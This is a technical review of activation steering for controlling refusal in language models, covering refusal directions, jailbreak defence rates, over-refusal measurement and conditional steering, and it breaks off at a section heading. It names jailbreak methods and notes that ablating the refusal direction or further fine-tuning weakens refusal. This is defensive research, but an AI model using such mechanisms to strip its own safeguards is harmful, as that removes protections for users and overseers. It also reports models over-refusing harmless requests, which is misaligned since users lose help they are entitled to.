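# Steering Refusal Inside Language Models: How It Works, What Labelled Data It Needs, and Why Deployment Is Hard

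## Refusal, activations and the claim about annotated data

A large language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers who release such a model as a chat assistant train it to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. Researchers call this behaviour refusal. The model may still answer a harmful request, often because a user has written a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past the safety training. It may also decline a harmless request that only looks dangerous, which is called over-refusal.

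Steering adjusts refusal after training has ended. It changes activations, the numbers a model computes as it runs, without changing the weights, the parameters set during training. Some related methods adjust refusal with a small, permanent change to the weights. Both approaches attract interest because safety policies change and ordinary safety training is slow to repeat. How much effort they save is disputed, since they also need labelled examples and have drawbacks of their own once a service depends on them.

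### Layers, activations and directions

Nearly all current chat models use the transformer design. The model first turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers; Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion parameters, uses 4,096 numbers per token. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in this model. Each layer makes two additions to it. An attention step gathers information from this token and the earlier ones and adds the result. Then a small network called an MLP, which works on one token at a time, computes something further and adds that:

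x̃ = x + Attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x at the next layer = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it. Its value for a given token at a given layer is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space. When researchers say that a concept corresponds to a direction, they usually mean two things. First, activations from texts that involve the concept lie further along the arrow than activations from other texts. The distance along the arrow is the dot product of the activation with an arrow of length one. Second, moving an activation along the arrow changes the model's output as though more of the concept were present. A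 direction can predict refusal very well without influencing it, so researchers can establish the second property only by changing activations and observing the output.

### How models ordinarily learn to refuse

A model fresh from pretraining has learned to continue text and does not reliably refuse anything. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers, including refusals of harmful requests. Preference training follows. A judge, human or machine, compares two answers to the same prompt and marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model on these judgements and then train the chat model to score well with it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model and adjusts the weights to raise, on average over all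 pairs, the quantity

log σ( β · [ log π(c)/π₀(c) − log π(r)/π₀(r) ] )

Here π(c) and π(r) are the probabilities that the model gives to the chosen and rejected answers, and π₀ denotes the same probabilities before preference training. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how far training can move the model from its starting point. The quantity grows as the chosen answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. For refusal training, the chosen answer is a refusal if the prompt is harmful and a helpful reply if it is harmless.

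Few developers publish the data behind this. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) released theirs in full with *Tülu 3*, when no developer of a top-50 model on the public ranking Chatbot Arena had done so. Their SFT mixture contains 939,344 prompts, of which 110,983, about 12%, come from three safety collections: 10,983 from CoCoNot and 50,000 each from WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix. The preference stage used 425,145 prompts, 63,695 of them from the same three collections. Only some of these safety prompts are examples of refusing harm, because CoCoNot also covers requests that a model should decline as incomplete or unanswerable, and the other two collections mix harmful prompts with benign ones. The team also used OpenAI's GPT-4o, rather than human writers, to replace existing answers that came from weak models.

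The team then retrained the eight-billion-parameter model without the safety collections. Its average over six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while its score on a broad knowledge test hardly moved (62.1 to 62.0) and its arithmetic score rose slightly (76.2 to 76.9). The safety data therefore improved safety without visible harm to other skills. The model still reached 74.7 without that data, which suggests that the general chat data also taught some refusal. The eight-billion-parameter model needed only 32 GPUs for six hours of SFT, while the 70-billion-parameter version needed 64 GPUs for 50 hours.

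One team chose to use 111,000 prompts, but these results don't show that this is the minimum. Later work has tried to use less labelled data. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) picks the most useful training examples with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as a few active features out of many thousands. *Safety Instincts* (2025) describes a training method that needs only unlabelled prompts and brings models to refuse over 98% of jailbreak prompts on average. In the same paper, an extra round of DPO, a standard training method, raised the share of jailbreak prompts that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused from 84.3% to 98.2%, but cut its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat quality, from 50.0 to 31.7. Mixing safety data into a large and varied training set, as in Tülu 3, may harm chat quality less than adding safety training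 at the end.

### One direction for refusal

By 2024 researchers had reported directions for truth, sentiment, humour and several other concepts. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for one that governs refusal. They studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model they compared activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and used another 32 of each to choose the best of many candidate directions. When they added the chosen direction to the residual stream at one layer, models began to refuse harmless instructions that they would normally answer. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. Changing activations along the same direction can also weaken refusal.

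In the yoga example, the model gave a safety reason for refusing, as if the request had been harmful. A direction computed from harmful and harmless prompts may well carry both "this is harmful" and "decline this", because these models refuse nearly all harmful prompts and the two properties therefore occur together in the data. Later research supports this explanation. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) cites 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues that identified separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and *Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) lists further studies that found several refusal directions and a more complex geometry. The 2024 result still holds as a claim about control, since one direction was enough to produce refusal in all 13 models, but it is too simple as a full description of what happens inside a model when it refuses.

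Those 256 instructions are about 0.2% of Tülu 3's 111,000, but that figure understates the data steering needs. All 13 models had already been through safety training, and the direction made use of a behaviour that this training had produced.

### The two claims

One argument for steering is that it lets operators change a safety policy without retraining the model. Ghosh, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Yet Effective Method for Non-Refusing Context Relevant Fine-grained Safety Steering*, call fine-tuning for evolving safety policies "costly and impractical" and their own steering method data-efficient. Their example is a character in a crime-themed video game who must be able to talk about crime while the operator blocks a few specific kinds of content. Retraining a model for each such product makes little sense. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Training-Free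 Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, add that an operator can quickly switch such a method on or off, log each version and respond to a new jailbreak without retraining. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* describes a possible new paradigm of flexible, task-specific tuning. Even *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a forum post about the shortcomings of these methods, acknowledges that they use much less data than fine-tuning.

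Critics make two complaints about data. The first is that steering needs its own annotated data, meaning examples labelled by a person, a model or a rule. Most methods compute their direction from a contrast set, which consists of two groups of examples, only one of which has the target property, so the examples have to be sorted first. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026), which itself proposes a steering method, calls this reliance "an inherent limitation" of existing methods but adds that the pairs are easy to construct. Ghosh and colleagues also criticise earlier steering work for needing annotated data. The second complaint, made in *SafeSteer* (2026), is that methods that retrain a model's internal representations still require a lot of general-purpose data. This complaint is more about volume than annotation, because the data need not carry safety labels.

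The choice of examples also matters. Bodin and colleagues built a direction for the Tülu 3 model from each of seven datasets, using 128 refused and 128 answered examples each time. They scored each direction by the share of test prompts on which it could change the outcome, and the scores ranged from 0.73 for Do-Not-Answer to 0.99 for WildGuardMix. A small contrast set can therefore work very well, but an operator may not know in advance which sets will.

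The other complaint is about flexible deployment, which means changing the policy, the model, the users or the strictness without repeating the whole procedure. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) points out that a fixed direction adds almost no computation per token but needs a separate offline computation for every new concept. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ*, object to the ongoing overhead. Steering requires hooks, extra code that intercepts the model's activations, and the intervention is repeated for every answer the service generates. Si and colleagues, though sympathetic to methods of this kind, note that they work only on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A company that serves its own closed model has the same access, so the restriction applies to its customers.

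Most of these writers are promoting a method of their own and describe rival methods in ways that favour it. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) instead compares existing methods, giving DPO and three kinds of steering the same number of training examples on three models. Against AIM, a well-known role-play jailbreak, the untreated models gave harmful answers to 41% of requests. DPO cut that to 3%. The best steering method, which learns a flow that transforms activations, cut it only to 31%, and the two that add fixed directions left it at about 41%. In a separate test on the smallest model, flow-based steering matched or beat DPO in some settings where data was scarce but carefully filtered. These results fit a modest version of the proponents' claim, that steering can help when good data is scarce, but they are evidence against any general claim that it does more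 with the same data.

Ghosh and colleagues also argue that ordinary safety training is fragile, because later fine-tuning can undo it. Guan and colleagues confirmed this when further training on harmless instructions raised the DPO models' failure rate under AIM from 3% to 44%. But steering did not avoid the problem, since the flow-steered models' failure rate also rose, from 31% to 60%.

### What the labels describe

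"Annotated data" can mean several kinds of label, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing them. Arditi and colleagues needed only to label each prompt as harmful or harmless. They took harmful instructions from existing safety benchmarks and harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, so each prompt's source determined its label.

A second kind of label describes the model's response. *ALTSTEER* (2026) uses only harmful prompts and sorts them by whether the unsteered model refused or complied. Because the prompts are about equally harmful, the resulting direction should reflect refusal itself more closely. These labels are easy to produce, since the model generates the responses and a classifier can sort them, but they apply to only one model and go out of date when the operator replaces it. *WildGuard* (2024) provides both kinds of label in a training set of 86,759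 items that covers harmful and benign prompts as well as refusals and compliant answers.

Policy categories are harder to label, because an annotator has to decide which rule a request breaks. Ghosh and colleagues used CatQA, with 11 categories of harmful question, and BeaverTails, with 14 categories of harm. Their procedure needs unsafe examples sorted by category and a safe set to compare them with. They still call it unsupervised, because it doesn't use labels for whether the model's responses are safe. A company whose policy uses different categories would have to sort the examples again.

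Test labels are easy to overlook because they are not used to compute the direction. The operator uses them to choose the layer and the steering strength (the number that multiplies the direction before it is added), and to judge whether the result is a success. Arditi and colleagues used a refusal score, which looks for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and a safety score from Llama Guard 2, a classifier that marks answers as safe or unsafe. The two scores can disagree, since an incoherent answer may contain no refusal phrase and still be marked safe.

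### How researchers measure success

The defence success rate is the share of jailbreak prompts that a model refuses. *Safety Instincts* averages it over 20 jailbreak methods. Many papers instead report the attack success rate, the share of attacks that obtain a harmful answer. The two rates add up to 100% only if every answer is either a refusal or harmful, but strong steering can produce gibberish, which is neither.

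A model that refuses everything has a perfect defence success rate, so evaluations also need to count refusals of harmless prompts. The usual tests are XSTest and OR-Bench, which use harmless requests that sound unsafe. Results from different tests of this kind are hard to compare. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) reports that a single treated model refused 6.8% of the prompts in a test called PHTest and 27.9% of those in OR-Bench. Si and colleagues surveyed 27 papers on training-free methods, and their overview lists an over-refusal test for only five.

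Utility is performance on ordinary tasks. Common benchmarks are MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and IFEval (instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs). Using only one benchmark can be misleading. For example, in the comparison by Guan and colleagues, flow-based steering lowered the average MMLU score from 65.9% to 61.6% but raised HumanEval from 74.7% to 79.3%.

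## Computing a refusal direction and adding it to every prompt

The simplest steering method uses one direction for all prompts. An operator computes the direction once from a contrast set, chooses a layer, and adds the direction to that layer's activations every time the model runs. Many more elaborate methods begin with the same computation. A weakness of the simple method is that it makes the same addition whatever the user asks.

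### Subtracting two averages

The operator starts with two groups of prompts, one that the model refuses and one that it answers. Chat models receive each prompt inside a template, a set of fixed markers that show where the user's message ends and the assistant's answer begins. The operator runs every prompt through the model in this form and records the activation x at one layer and one token position. The token is usually one of the markers after the user's message, because by then the model has read the whole request and has not yet begun to answer. The operator then averages each group and subtracts:

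μ₁ = average of x over the refused prompts

μ₀ = average of x over the answered prompts

r = μ₁ − μ₀

Researchers call r the difference in means. Averaging cancels most of what varies from prompt to prompt within a group, such as the topic, but preserves any overall difference between the groups, including unintended ones. If the harmful prompts are all commands and the harmless ones all questions, r will partly represent that grammatical difference.

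During generation the operator replaces the activation at the chosen layer with

x′ = x + λr

and lets the remaining layers continue from there. The length of r carries information too, since it is the distance between the two averages. With λ = 1, an activation at the average of the answered prompts lands on the average of the refused ones. Arditi and colleagues added r at this full length and at every token position. Other researchers first shrink r to length one, so that λ is itself the distance moved. Some steer only while the model is writing its answer and leave the activations of the prompt alone.

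Borah, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tested the method in *Always Refuse*. They computed the two averages for Llama 3.1 8B from about 3,900 safe and 3,900 unsafe prompts, then steered at layer 20 during the first steps of each answer. On 2,000 harmful jailbreak prompts from the WildJailbreak benchmark, steering raised the refusal rate from 45.1% to 68.6%. A written reminder to act responsibly, placed in the system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message), raised it only to 49.9%. With steering, the model also refused 15 of 210 harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks (7.1%), up from 11 (5.2%), but this sample is too small to measure the increase in refusals precisely. Steering worked best when the harmful intent was explicit. It often failed on technical requests where an innocent purpose is plausible, such as questions about mixing chemicals.

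### The first principal component

An operator can also pool the two groups and look for the direction in which the activations vary most. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Antidote*, do this with activations from the last token of the prompt. If x̄ is the average of all n pooled activations, the covariance matrix

C = (1/n) Σ (x − x̄)(x − x̄)ᵀ

describes how they spread out. Its eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the direction of greatest spread, known as the first principal component. The operator uses this vector, which has length one, in place of r.

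A short calculation shows when the two recipes agree. For two groups of equal size,

C = W + ¼ r rᵀ

where W is the average spread inside the groups. If the groups are far apart compared with their internal spread, the second term dominates and the principal component points almost exactly along r. If the prompts differ more in some other respect, such as length or language, the component may follow that difference instead. The calculation uses no labels, but it doesn't dispense with them either. An eigenvector has no preferred sign, so somebody still has to know which end of the arrow belongs to the harmful prompts. Another version takes the principal component of the differences between paired examples, and this one does use the labels from the start.

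### Choosing the layer and the token position

A model with 32 layers and five template tokens after the user's message offers 160 candidate directions. To compare them, Arditi and colleagues used a quick measure of refusal that requires no full answer. For each model they listed the tokens with which its refusals usually begin, such as the "I" of "I cannot". If P is the total probability of those tokens at the start of the answer, the measure is

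log P − log(1 − P)

which is positive when a refusal opening is more likely than not. A candidate had to meet three conditions. Adding it to harmless prompts had to make this measure positive on average. Taking it away had to leave the model's first-token probabilities on harmless prompts nearly unchanged. It also had to come from the first 80% of the layers, because a direction from the last few may simply promote particular words. From the candidates that passed, the team kept the one with the greatest measured effect on refusal of harmful prompts.

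The selected layer and token position vary widely between models. For Llama 3 8B, the search selected layer 12 of 32 and the fifth token from the end. For Llama 2 70B and Qwen 72B, it selected the last token, at layer 21 of 80 and layer 62 of 80 respectively. An operator who changes models therefore has to repeat the search, though it took only about an hour for the largest models.

Opening words are a crude sign of refusal. "I can do that" also starts with "I", and a refusal may begin "Here's why I cannot help". Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIC*, replaced this test with one that never looks at the output. It relies on cosine similarity, which is 1 when two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. They first find the 10% of layers in which harmful and harmless prompts have the least similar activations. Then they add each candidate to the harmless prompts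 and check how closely the result resembles the activations of untouched harmful prompts in those layers. They make the opposite change to the harmful prompts as well. The winning candidate has the highest total:

score = cos(steered harmless, harmful) + cos(reverse-steered harmful, harmless)

This method still requires prompts labelled by whether they are harmful. Its results largely agree with those of the older search. For Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 70B, both procedures selected the same layer and token, and for Llama 3.1 8B they selected neighbouring layers. The newer method failed on Gemma 2 27B, where it selected the first layer and adding the resulting direction produced almost no refusals.

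COSMIC's advantage appears when outputs are uninformative. Siu and colleagues instructed six models to answer every request with the same refusal, which makes the opening words useless for comparing candidates. When the instruction affected only the prompts used for selection, COSMIC chose the same layer and token as before in 10 of 12 cases. When it also affected the prompts used to compute r, the two groups of prompts no longer differed in the right way, and some directions became useless, which a better selection rule can't fix. Under steering, Qwen2.5 72B then refused 1% of harmless prompts, compared with 63% when only the selection prompts were affected.

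In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) studied where in the text to record activations. They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 20 target behaviours, including refusal, mentioning cats and answering with many emoji. They built each direction from activations recorded on a prompt that asks for the behaviour, on the prompt plus an answer, or on the answer alone. They used either the last token or the average over all tokens. They counted an output as a success if it showed the behaviour and was still readable.

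| Text used | Last token | Average of all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Prompt and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

The best source of activations is the moment just before the model begins to answer, where most refusal work records them. The answers are the worst source, even though they contain the behaviour itself. Ye and colleagues conclude that a useful direction represents what the model is about to do. To test this, they computed a direction from activations recorded just before the behaviour appears and removed it from the vectors built on prompts and answers. Success fell by 8 to 22 percentage points.

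An activation at the end of a prompt reflects the chat template and the question as well as the behaviour that follows. To isolate the behaviour, they also ran the same final question without the instructions and examples that call for that behaviour, and subtracted the resulting activation. With averaged vectors, this raised success over the usual method of subtracting a contrasting group's activations, from 60.1% to 86.3% on Gemma 2 9B and from 34.8% to 54.6% on Llama 3.1 8B.

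These results need some care when the aim is safety, because the study measures how easily a direction can produce refusal but not how well it singles out harmful prompts. Refusal makes up a quarter of the overall score, and the test questions were ordinary, so refusing a harmless request counted as a success. The ranking also has an exception on Qwen2.5 7B, where averaging over prompt and answer did slightly better than using the last token of the prompt (52.7% against 50.6%).

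### Choosing the strength

No formula gives λ, so researchers try several values. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) use a sensible rule, which is to choose the smallest strength at which the model refuses at least 90% of harmful prompts while over-refusal stays below a set limit. Shen and colleagues looked for the strengths at which answers became incoherent and sampled 20 values between them. The upper bound was 0.6 for Llama 3 8B and 16 for Gemma 2 9B, even though the direction had length one in both cases, presumably because activations differ in size between models. A value of λ tuned on one model is therefore of little help in choosing λ for another.

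A larger λ usually means more refusal, but Siu and colleagues found exceptions in models whose safety training was weak or had been undone. They used a variant of addition that moves every activation to the harmless average along r, then adds λr. Setting λ to 1 cut the attack success rate by 10–20% with little extra over-refusal. At λ values of 2 and 3, Gemma 2 9B gave harmful answers more often than without steering. An operator who raises λ without testing each value may make such a model less safe.

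### A worked example

A two-dimensional example shows why plain addition causes over-refusal. In the contrast set, the activations of refused prompts average (5, 2) and those of answered prompts average (1, 1). The difference is r = (4, 1), which has length √17, or about 4.12. An activation's position along r is its dot product with r divided by this length. The refused average lies at 5.34 and the answered average at 1.21, so the midpoint is 3.27. We assume that the model refuses any prompt whose activation lies beyond the midpoint.

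A harmful request disguised by a jailbreak has the activation (2, 3). Its position is (4·2 + 1·3)/4.12 = 2.67, which is below the midpoint, so the model answers the request. Steering with λ = 0.6 adds (2.4, 0.6) to the activation, making it (4.4, 3.6). Its position rises to 5.14, and the model refuses.

Adding the same vector to a harmless request at (1, 1) moves it to (3.4, 1.6). Its position along the refusal direction rises from 1.21 to 3.69, and the model refuses it too.

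A smaller λ would have worked in this example. Any λ between about 0.15 and 0.5 moves the disguised harmful request past the midpoint while leaving the harmless one short of it. But suppose another user asks how to kill a Python process (that is, stop a program), and this request sits at (2.5, 2). Its position is 2.91, which is closer to the midpoint than the disguised request, so any λ large enough to block the disguised request will also block this one.

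Addition moves every prompt the same distance along r, here 0.6 × 4.12 = 2.47, so it cannot change their order. It has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 3.27 to 0.80. Real models have no such sharp threshold, and their later layers can respond to the same shift differently for different prompts. This simplification still explains why refusals of harmful and harmless prompts usually rise together.

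### Changing about 5% of the activation

Shen and colleagues tried to limit the damage by changing fewer numbers. When they examined the entries of their principal component d, they found a few large values and a long tail of small ones. Their method, Jailbreak Antidote, keeps the largest 5% by absolute value and sets the rest to zero. With m as a list of ones and zeros marking the entries to keep, the intervention at the last token of the prompt is

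x′ = x + λ(d ⊙ m)

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, this changes about 205 of them at each steered layer. The preparation took under a minute for Llama 3 8B and just over five minutes for the 70-billion-parameter version.

The team tested nine models with 100 harmful requests under ten kinds of jailbreak, including role-play prompts, requests reworded in the past tense and automatically optimised strings of text. The average defence success rate rose from 68.9% to 99.4% on Llama 3 8B, from 61.4% to 100% on Llama 3 70B and from 55.3% to 95.5% on Qwen 2 7B. Gains were smaller on Llama 3.1 8B (63.1% to 78.0%) and Gemma 2 9B (54.5% to 78.1%). The paper gives the same defence rates for Gemma 2 2B as for Qwen 1.5 7B under every method, which is probably a copying error, so the figures for those two models are best ignored.

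Some other defences blocked more attacks than Jailbreak Antidote on particular models. SemanticSmoothLLM, which queries the model with several reworded versions of each prompt, blocked 86.6% of attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. But it made the model's answers to ordinary requests much worse. A judge preferred them to the undefended model's answers only 26.6% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. Jailbreak Antidote scored 51.9% on the same comparison, and its lowest score on any model was 47.4%.

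Attackers can also adapt to a defence. Jailbreak Antidote tested this by fixing the settings of its defence and letting three attack algorithms search for prompts that would get past it. On Llama 2 7B, the defence success rate against the strongest of these attacks was 83%, compared with 46% for the untreated model.

It is harder to say how much of this is due to the 5% mask. At a given λ, changing all the numbers hurt ordinary answers far more than changing 5% of them. But setting 95% of a vector's entries to zero also makes it shorter, so the comparison is partly between a weak push and a strong one. Shen and colleagues also made a fairer comparison by plotting safety against answer quality across many strengths. For Llama 3.1 8B, the results for 5% and 100% were nearly identical. The choice of entries does matter, since changing the largest ones worked better than changing a random selection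 in most cases.

The mask also does not solve the problem in the worked example. Jailbreak Antidote still adds the same vector to every prompt, so it can spare unrelated abilities but cannot distinguish the programmer from the attacker. The test of ordinary requests would barely reveal this, because few of them sound dangerous. One of the paper's examples shows how narrow the useful range of λ can be. At λ = 0.28, the model refuses a question about how people used to write anonymous racist letters and still writes a letter celebrating a colleague's biracial marriage, but at λ = 0.51 it refuses both.

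### Separating false refusal from true refusal

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, approached the trade-off from the other side. They left refusal of harmful prompts as it was and tried to remove only the mistaken refusals. Their method needs a third group of prompts, harmless ones that sound dangerous and that the model wrongly refuses. They took 128 of these from OR-Bench-Hard, along with 128 harmful and 128 ordinary harmless prompts, and computed two directions:

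r = average(harmful) − average(harmless)

w = average(dangerous-sounding) − average(harmless)

The second direction, w, should represent false refusal, but it overlaps heavily with the first. Removing w from the activations of Llama 2 7B stopped the model from refusing any of the harmless prompts that sound dangerous, but it also raised compliance with harmful prompts from 2.3% to 46.1%.

Wang and colleagues therefore take out of w the part that lies along r before using it. With r̂ as r scaled to length one,

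w′ = w − c (r̂ · w) r̂

where c is 1 for complete separation. (The paper writes this coefficient as λ, but it is not a steering strength.) Suppose that in the two-dimensional example the dangerous-sounding prompts average (3, 4). Then w = (2, 3), and with c = 1 the result is w′ = (−0.59, 2.35), at right angles to r. The method removes each activation's component along w′, and its position along r stays exactly where it was. On Llama 2 7B, compliance with harmful prompts was now 3.1%, and the model answered 65.6% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts, compared with 14.8% originally.

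The table shows the share of prompts each model answered before and after the change. The harmful column uses a stricter scoring method than the figures above, so its values for Llama 2 7B differ slightly.

| Model | OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | XSTest, hard subset (harmless) | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 60.9% → 74.2% | 56.1% → 57.6% | 3.2% → 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.3% → 47.6% | 86.4% → 93.9% | 3.1% → 6.1% |
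| Llama 2 7B | 14.8% → 65.6% | 13.6% → 42.4% | 1.6% → 5.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.5% → 26.7% | 24.3% → 34.8% | 1.6% → 2.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.7% → 30.5% | 40.9% → 51.5% | 2.3% → 0.8% |

Scores on knowledge and reasoning tests moved by about one point at most. The gains were generally larger on OR-Bench-Hard, which supplied the prompts used to compute w, than on XSTest, which the team had not used for this. Compliance with harmful prompts rose on three of the five models, though it stayed low. All the harmful test prompts were plain requests, so the results don't show whether the treated models resist jailbreaks as well as before.

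The coefficient c gives the operator some control over borderline cases. When asked how to cut the heads off fish for cooking, Llama 2 7B refused at c = 1, answered with a warning at 0.8 and gave plain instructions at 0.6. Lower values also let more harmful requests through, and the researchers suggest values between 0.8 and 1 for most of the models they tried.

Wang and colleagues tried combining the two ideas on Llama 2 7B, removing false refusal while adding true refusal. Adding r made the model safer, but it also brought back refusals of dangerous-sounding prompts and lowered scores on general tests. The only exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, where one score rose from 45.3 to 64.6. The researchers attribute this to the model declining more questions, which TruthfulQA rewards, so a test like this can make an over-cautious model look better than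 it is.

The large fall in false refusals suggests that directions other than r also contribute to refusal. If the model's decision depended only on the position along r, removing a component at right angles to r would change nothing. Layer differences in Llama 3 8B also suggest this. The best directions for true refusal came from around layer 13, and those for false refusal moved to around layer 24 as the separation increased.

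### Eleven directions with a similar trade-off

If refusal has several directions, choosing a better one might ease the trade-off. Joad and colleagues tested this with 11 categories of request that a model should decline or often does decline. Six concern safety or policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two cover things the model can't do, including requests that treat it as a person with a body. Two cover incomplete or unanswerable questions, and the last covers harmless prompts that models often refuse. For each category, they computed a difference in means from 32 prompts in that category and 32 harmless ones.

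The directions are clearly distinct. Most pairs in Gemma 2 9B have a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some are nearly perpendicular. Sampling error can't explain these differences, because directions computed from different prompts of the same category typically have a similarity above 0.95. The directions for the safety categories form one cluster, and those for incapable, incomplete and unanswerable requests form another.

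The team then steered the model along each direction and tested it on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The table gives the range across all 11 directions for Gemma 2 9B.

| Steering strength | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89–97% | 20–29% |
| 30 | 91–99% | 38–82% |
| 60 | 94–100% | 47–100% |
| 100 | 98–100% | 88–100% |

The directions have almost identical effects at a strength of 10. They also agree at 100, the setting used in the paper's main comparison, but only because the model refuses nearly everything. They differ most between these strengths. At 30, the direction for unqualified advice makes the model refuse 82% of harmless prompts, while four others make it refuse 38–40%. Much of this difference arises because some directions need a higher strength to have the same effect. Llama 3 8B at a strength of 1 gives a cleaner comparison, refusing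 46–60% of harmful prompts and 30–34% of harmless ones, whichever direction the team used. The direction for incomplete requests on Qwen 7B is a clear exception, as it made the model refuse only about half the prompts at a strength where the others made it refuse nearly all.

The comparison with the unsteered models is less reliable. The researchers built the test set so that an unsteered model would refuse half of each group, but their detailed results for Llama show refusal rates of 44% and 26% at zero steering strength. If Gemma's baseline were 50%, mild steering towards refusal would have cut over-refusal by more than half. The baseline affects the size of the improvement over no steering, but not the similarity between directions.

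The choice of direction had a stronger influence on the wording of refusals. When steered with the direction for requests that treat it as a person, Gemma justified all its refusals of 25 harmful prompts by saying what an AI can't do. Asked how to steal money from an old woman, it replied that it was an AI assistant and not capable of stealing. With the direction for incomplete requests, it said in 76% of cases that it didn't understand. With the general safety direction, it always appealed to harm, law or ethics. The effect was weaker on Llama, which most often used safety language even with the first direction.

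Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to explain why different directions have such similar effects. An SAE represents an activation using a few active features, and the one for Gemma has 16,384 features in total. Each feature has a direction in activation space, and the directions of the active features add up to approximately the original activation. For each category, the team measured how much more often each feature was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. They averaged the directions of the ten features with the largest differences and steered with the result. Refusal and over-refusal again rose together. Steering with randomly chosen features had a much weaker and less regular effect.

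Of the top 1,000 features for each of the 11 categories, between 878 and 893 were shared by all the categories, depending on the layer. The researchers describe these as a shared core of refusal, with a tail of further features that belong to one or a few categories. On this account, the core determines whether the model refuses, the tail shapes the reason it gives, and adding any refusal direction activates the core because every direction contains some of it.

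This fits the measured cosine similarities. Suppose each direction is the sum of a common vector and a private vector of equal length, and all these vectors are at right angles to one another. Any two directions then have a cosine similarity of exactly ½, in the middle of the range the team measured. Directions can therefore differ considerably and still push equally hard along the common vector, which is the part that matters.

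The size of the core is less certain than the steering result. An SAE activates few features at any one token, so a list of 1,000 may include many that barely distinguish the two groups, which could inflate the overlap. Individual features also have unstable meanings. When the team had GPT-4 label them from the prompts that activate them most, one feature appeared to concern missing attachments in one dataset and malware in another.

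These results are discouraging for an operator who wants to block only one kind of content, as in the example of the crime-themed video game. A direction built from hate-speech prompts also affects how the model responds to prompts unrelated to hate speech. At a strength of 30, Gemma refused 65% of harmless prompts with the hate-speech direction, compared with 59% with the general safety direction.

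## Switching the intervention on only for harmful prompts

A gate tests the activations while the model reads a prompt and turns on steering only if the prompt passes. The test can use a different direction and layer from the steering, so it may separate requests that plain addition cannot, such as the disguised harmful request and the Python question in the worked example.

### A second vector as the test

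*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) introduced CAST, which later papers on gating often use as a baseline. CAST needs two vectors. The refusal vector r makes the model decline, as before, and the condition vector c represents a class of prompts, such as harmful ones.

To compute r, the team took harmless instructions and followed each with the opening of a refusal ("Sorry I can't") or of a helpful answer ("Sure! Let me"). They recorded activations only on those openings. Both groups contain the same instructions, so r should represent refusal without also representing harm. To compute c, they compared harmful prompts with harmless ones, averaging activations over all the tokens of each prompt. Each vector is the first principal component, computed separately for each layer.

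When a prompt arrives, CAST takes the activation x at the gate's layer and finds its projection onto c, which is the part of x that lies along c:

p = (x·c / c·c) c

The score is the cosine similarity between the activation and this projection:

s = cos(x, p)

If s exceeds a threshold θ, CAST adds λr at a chosen set of later layers and keeps adding it for every token of the answer. Otherwise the model runs unchanged.

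Suppose c = (0, 1) and θ = 0.7. The activation (3, 4) has length 5 and its projection is (0, 4), so s = 16/(5·4) = 0.8 and CAST steers. The activation (4, 3) has the projection (0, 3) and scores 9/(5·3) = 0.6, so CAST does not steer. The longer activation (30, 40) also scores 0.8. So does (3, −4), because its projection is (0, −4) and their dot product is still 16. The score is the fraction of an activation's length that lies along the line through c, in either direction.

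Scores in real models are far smaller, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016. The best threshold for harmful prompts was between 0.03 and 0.14 for six of the seven models in the main experiment, and 0.558 for the seventh, Zephyr. The team's code passes each entry of p through tanh, a function that keeps it between −1 and 1, to make the score more predictable.

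CAST runs this test once, on the prompt, so it adds almost no computation to a long answer. But it cannot respond to harmful material that appears only in the answer.

### Searching for the layer, the threshold and the direction of comparison

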